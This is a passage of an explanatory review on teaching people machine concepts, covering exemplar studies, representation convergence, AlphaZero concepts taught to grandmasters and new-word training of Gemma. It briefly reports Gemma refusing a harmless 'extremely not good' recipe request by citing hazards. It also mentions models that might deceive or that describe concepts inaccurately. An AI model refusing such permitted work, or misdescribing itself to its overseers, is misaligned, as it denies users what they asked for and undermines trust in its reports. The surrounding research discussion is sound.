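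Some researchers have replaced the people in such tests with language models. In *ConSim* (2025), a language model receives the explanation and a description of the task, studies some examples of another model's answers, and then predicts more of them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model may bypass the explanation. For instance, it can judge for itself whether a film review is positive and give that judgment as its prediction.

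Patil's results suggest another reason for caution, because people did much worse with near clumps than with far ones, though both should be equally good for a learner with almost unlimited recall. Exemplars or borderline cases may therefore be far more useful to a language model that can reread every example than to a person.

### What people prefer, believe and can predict

People can rate an explanation highly even if it doesn't help them make better predictions. Hase and Bansal asked students whether each explanation showed why the system had answered as it did. On the income data, students gave prototypes the lowest average rating, although prototypes most clearly improved their predictions on altered inputs across the two types of data. Students rated the combined explanations second highest on the income data, but these improved predictions about incomes by only 0.3 points across both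 tests.

Higher ratings didn't clearly go with correct predictions on individual questions either. For film reviews, accuracy was between 2.9 percentage points lower and 5.2 points higher when an explanation was rated 5 instead of 4. The experiment may have missed a small connection, but ratings are clearly a poor substitute for a test.

Ratings are a particularly weak test of descriptions of units. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises earlier studies that showed people a unit's strongest inputs and asked how well a description matched them. People shown U's nine strongest bars would probably give full marks to the misleading description "very long and very bright".

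People's sense of how well they are doing is sometimes right. Photographs made Borowski's participants more confident and more accurate, but Celar and Byrne's participants preferred counterfactuals that didn't improve their predictions.

People can predict a system's decisions well without being able to state its rule. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people predicted an AI system's decisions and also explained in their own words how it made them. An explanation was right if it included short peaks or troughs in the data. Among people who had seen fully correct explanations, 14 stated the rule, and 12 of these predicted at least 80% of the decisions. But about half of all the people who predicted that well described some other rule or none.

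Among people whose explanations were 85% correct, 17 stated the rule, but only 8 of them reached 80%. Some of the other 9 may have understood the rule less well than their scores imply, because even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that people can learn a boundary without a definition, or learn a definition without being able to apply it reliably. A researcher who used only one of the two measures would have misjudged many of these people.

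### The results side by side

| Study | Modes compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibaut and Gelaes | Definition against remembered exemplars | Sorting new items | Exemplars influenced people when new items looked similar enough |
| Students in Ohio and Missouri | Definition with and without exemplars | Matching new examples to concepts | Exemplars helped by 0.74 to 1.67 standard deviations |
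| Khan and colleagues | Clear cases against borderline ones | Teachers' first choice | 26 of 31 chose an extreme case, none a borderline one |
| Patil and colleagues | Clear, spread-out, borderline and random exemplars | Sorting new lines | Clear and spread-out lines worked best, borderline lines worst |
| Milli and colleagues | Typical or contrasting exemplars against random ones | Sorting new items | 18% against 8% for lines, 76% against 71% for shapes |
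| Hase and Bansal | Rule, boundary and prototype | Predicting a network's answers | Prototypes helped with altered inputs, but no reliable ranking |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | Rule against exemplars | Understanding a system and using its advice | Rules helped understanding slightly, neither improved decisions |
| Sixt and colleagues | Boundary and concept displays against exemplars | Identifying what a classifier uses | Exemplars beat concept displays and roughly matched counterfactuals |
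| Lai, Liu and Tan | Written guidelines and exemplars | Spotting fake reviews | Tutorials helped |

Most of these experiments tested ordinary cases, but there is some evidence on borderline and unfamiliar inputs. Patil's test lines included borderline ones, and many of Hase and Bansal's altered reviews were unlike anything a real reviewer would write. Sixt's participants had to work out what the classifier based its answers on, which is part of explaining them.

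None of the experiments tested whether people could combine a machine concept with other concepts, or whether they could find their own errors. Researchers could add both tests fairly easily, with questions like those we asked about U.

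## Machine concepts for which people have no word

No single word describes the bars that make U fire, but a short sentence about length and brightness does. Other machine concepts may depend on features that people have no terms for or can't perceive. Researchers can still show people examples of such a concept, or cases on either side of its boundary, without naming anything. A definition is the hardest mode to use for these concepts because it needs terms for the features.

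### Partly overlapping concepts

Hewitt and colleagues draw two overlapping circles, one for the concepts people have and one for those machines have. Their example of a concept that only a machine might have comes from 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game was nothing like what top players usually do. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the program may have recognised a general pattern on the board that no human player had thought of.

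Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection would reveal differences even among the concepts that people and machines seem to share, although the circles make each concept look either shared or not. They would therefore add a small M, for "machine", to "sentiment" in the name of OpenAI's "sentiment neuron". People who look for familiar ideas in a network tend to find them, and a familiar label makes this more likely.

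A new label prevents a false assumption but doesn't explain anything. For example, nobody understands a neuron better because it is called "Neuron 1383". Hewitt and colleagues want new words that are general enough to use often, unlike a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and more informative than "thing". People should also be able to combine them with other words, as they combine "house" with "boat" to get "houseboat".

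Hewitt and colleagues concede that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and clumsy. This is a weaker claim than their title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, and it makes their disagreement with people who think our existing words are enough mostly one about convenience. The difficulty is more serious when a description is too long for anyone to use, or mentions features that nobody can perceive.

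Others expect the problem to disappear as larger models come to share our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that adversarial examples, such as the noisy panda, will probably persist, and that machines with superhuman abilities will widen the gap between their concepts and ours. The second point isn't conclusive, because a machine can outperform people just by calculating more, as a pocket calculator does at long division without having a new concept of division.

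### Evidence that models converge

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One of their reasons was that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks that can do many tasks should end up more alike.

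Huh and colleagues tested this by comparing neighbours. Suppose we have a thousand pictures with captions. For each picture, we find the ten others that a vision model places closest to it. We then find the ten captions that a language model places closest to the picture's own caption, and count how many picture-caption pairs appear on both lists. Better language models agreed more with a vision model, but the overlap reached only about 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give about 0.01 in our example, so the agreement is real but far from complete.

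Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, checked whether such trends were genuine. Similarity scores can rise just because models are larger, or because researchers compare many stages of two networks and combine the results. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data to see what scores unrelated representations would get. After correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of points mostly stopped rising with model size, but neighbour measures still rose. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

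The correction is in dispute. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that it can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the highest score across many stages. They therefore think that whether whole arrangements converge is still an open question.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. This suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design rather than what they learn. But the scores come from a measure that compares whole arrangements, and Gröger and colleagues found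 that measures of this kind could be inflated.

Most of this evidence compares machines with other machines, and machines could converge on concepts that people don't have. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if human brains share the same representation, larger models should also match recordings of brain activity better. Zimmermann's experiment with vision models is not encouraging, since people predicted the behavior of units in larger models no better than in a model from 2014.

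Even networks with identical representation spaces could have different concepts. Two networks could place every bar at the same point at an early stage, and later one could contain U while the other contained a unit without the odd corner. Every similarity measure applied at the early stage would give a perfect score, but the two units would respond differently to 1% of bars.

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

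DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) nevertheless found that many human chess concepts could be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players don't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

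AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that explores how the game might continue. Schut and colleagues started with positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. They hoped these positions would involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training.

For each position, they took the continuation that the search preferred and several worse ones, and recorded the network's internal values along each. A second program then looked for a feature direction that satisfied this condition at every step:

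reading on the preferred continuation ≥ reading on the worse continuation

For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. The program selected the direction with the smallest total weight, which usually gives most units a weight of zero. Each direction it found was a candidate concept. For example, the reading along one direction might rise as White's pieces become more active.

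Most candidates were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages. In the first, they tested whether a candidate could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions that fitted the candidate. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others.

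This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students learned more from positions that fitted a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. But they also got better at random positions, so the lessons may have improved their chess in general as well as teaching them a particular concept.

The other filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues found the main directions in the network's values for AlphaZero's own games and, separately, for games between grandmasters. They then tried to rebuild each candidate as a weighted sum of directions from each set in turn. A candidate passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

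The novelty filter compares a concept with what grandmasters play, which may differ from what they understand. A player may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent.

### What the grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters who took part had all won world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. They first tried to solve four positions for each concept, then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried to solve new positions. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

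| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Scores improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which measures how much the average might vary by chance. That seems too small, because changes of this kind across 13 concepts give a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck, but it is much less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

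A bigger problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group. They compared concept positions with random ones when they taught earlier versions of AlphaZero, but not when they taught people. We therefore don't know how much the grandmasters would have improved after studying any dozen of AlphaZero's surprising moves.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves. But the researchers had picked positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so advice to avoid the obvious move could have helped even a world champion.

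Two of the positions show how hard it is to say what a player was supposed to learn. In one, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero moved it to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White a few moves later. In the other, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice next to its own king.

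According to Schut and colleagues, both plans use tactical threats to gain a long-term advantage. They also found a link between this concept and the familiar idea of space, or how much of the board a player controls. But they admit that exactly what the two positions have in common may be unclear. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of its four positions before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

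That doesn't show that the player had grasped the concept, since a grandmaster can also find a good move by calculation. The paper calls the positions prototypes, but they are exemplars in the sense used here, because each is a real position that meets the concept's conditions. The players received neither a definition nor similar positions where the concept didn't apply.

A better test would mix positions that fit the concept with similar ones that don't, and ask players to tell them apart. It could also include positions where the obvious move is best, to identify players who had only learned to distrust obvious moves. Until someone runs such a test, the study is decent evidence that experts can learn something from a machine's examples without a verbal explanation, but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts the researchers found.

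### Giving a language model a new word

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and does all its later calculations with these numbers. Hewitt and colleagues give a model a new word, or neologism, by adding it to the model's vocabulary with a starting embedding, which may be random or copied from an existing word.

Next, they write prompts that contain the new word, and pair each prompt with an answer that shows the concept and another that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new word's embedding to make the answers that show the concept more likely and the others less likely. Nothing else changes, so the model works exactly as before on prompts without the word.

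Researchers had Google's Gemma model write several answers to each question and score them, to find out what it treats as a good answer. They used the highest-scoring answer as an example of the concept and the lowest-scoring one as the contrast. They then used the new word for "good" to ask for answers that were "extremely good" or "extremely not good", and had Gemma score 50 of each. The "extremely good" answers averaged 3.8 out of 5, and the "extremely not good" answers averaged 3.2.

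The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4, but the answers themselves are more informative. When asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma wrote one in rich, effusive language. When asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused and said hazardous ingredients could cause harm. Gemma had never seen "not" used with the new word in training, but refusals were often among the answers it scored lowest.

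Someone who read a few dozen such answers could learn that a bad answer, by Gemma's standard, is often a refusal. She could use the new word to request as many examples as she liked, including some of the opposite. To show that the word captures something that ordinary "good" doesn't, researchers would need to compare the answers that the two words produce.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma a new word for each of seven concepts, including flattery, refusals and wrong answers, and then asked it what the words meant. Gemma could often describe them, although its training had included no descriptions. The researchers checked each description by putting it in the prompt instead of the word and measuring how far Gemma's answers moved from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. On average, the words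 themselves moved the answers 92% of the way, long descriptions moved them 83%, and the first synonym Gemma gave moved them 25%.

Some of the synonyms make no sense to people. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Such words are called machine-only synonyms.

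The longer descriptions can mislead people too. For the word that meant wrong answers, the description included instructions to sound confused or unhelpful, answer with random words or characters, and make spelling mistakes. These instructions moved Gemma's answers 127% of the way, making them even worse than the wrong answers it had learned from. But a person who read the description as a definition would expect gibberish, and might not recognise a fluent answer with a false date as an example. The check measures how a description affects the model, so researchers would have to test separately what people learn from it.

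People already have names for all seven of these concepts. A later experiment came closer to a concept without a name. Its new word meant roughly "an answer that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable than a reference answer", and it is hard to say what such answers have in common. Gemma produced them 67% of the time when the prompt used the word, and 28% of the time when the prompt gave five examples instead. The researchers also combined the word with new words for "short" and "containing numbers", with mixed results.

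People can therefore use a word for a machine concept without understanding it, much as Putnam could talk about elms. The model might not be able to explain the word to them. Hewitt says in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that researchers don't yet know when models can describe what they have learned.

### Learning by talking with the model

Kim and colleagues want models to teach people through conversation. The model would track what a person knows and finds confusing, and choose its next explanation accordingly. This follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best from tasks they can't yet do alone but can do with help. In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde made the related argument that interpretability is a problem of two-way communication.

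In the imagined chess lessons, the model might label one of its concepts "super_chess_37" and introduce it through puzzles just beyond the player's ability. Schut and colleagues also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds. A player could then find out where a plan stops working, which the grandmasters' fixed examples couldn't show.

These lessons depend on the model describing its own concepts accurately, but language models sometimes define a concept one way and apply it another. A tutor that left out U's exception would probably also ignore it when marking answers, so a student could get full marks in every lesson and still get the exception wrong.

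Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be the wrong tool if a model is deceptive, and for safety-critical uses they recommend examining the model's internal workings. They also suggest combining the two approaches by switching parts of a network on and off while the model explains what is changing, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. If the explanation didn't match the measured changes, researchers would know something was wrong. This could expose honest mistakes as well as lies, but only about the parts they tested.

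### Could some concepts be beyond us?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of the idea of a wholly untranslatable language. We have reason to think that some noises are a language only if we can interpret many of them, and to interpret them we have to assume that the speakers agree with us about a great deal, such as whether it is raining. We can then discover that they have a few concepts we lack, but we could never have evidence that all their concepts are alien.

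This is good advice for studying machines. We notice U's odd corner because we already understand how U treats the other 99% of bars. But Davidson was writing about speakers and their beliefs, while a machine concept exists whether or not anyone can interpret it. His argument therefore can't show that people could understand every machine concept.

Thomas Nagel thought Davidson's argument failed even for thinkers. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They could never understand general relativity, and one of them might use Davidson's argument to conclude that there was nothing there to understand. That would be a mistake, and we could be making the same one about beings more intelligent than us.

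The linguist Noam Chomsky makes a similar point with rats, which can learn many mazes but not one where the correct turns depend on prime numbers. Human minds are also a product of biology, so he expects them to have limits too. The physicist David Deutsch disagrees, arguing in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people, unlike rats, can create new explanations and use tools to extend their memory and speed, so they can understand anything that can be explained.

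Both sides could be right about a rule with a thousand conditions. A person with a computer can apply it to any input, but she can't hold the whole rule in her mind. She can understand the concept if understanding only requires correct predictions, but probably not if she also has to explain them without the computer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that people can understand networks that generalise, meaning networks that do well on inputs they weren't trained on. They call this explanatory optimism and present it as a conjecture that their field needs in order to succeed. The conjecture is somewhat plausible. A network that had only memorised its training examples would fail on new ones, so one that succeeds must have found some regularity, and science has a good record of explaining regularities.

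But a regularity can be useful to a network and still be too complicated for people to understand. A rule with a thousand conditions is much shorter than a list of a million examples, so a network could use it to generalise. People may also be unable to perceive the regularity. For example, Ilyas and colleagues' classifier learned to recognise ordinary photographs by training on image changes that people could not see.

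Instruments can sometimes reveal features that people can't perceive. For example, botanists use photographs to study the ultraviolet markings that bees see on flowers. Researchers can similarly magnify the changes to a picture until people can see them, though the result often looks like coloured static. People would still have to find a pattern in the static that they could recognise in another picture.
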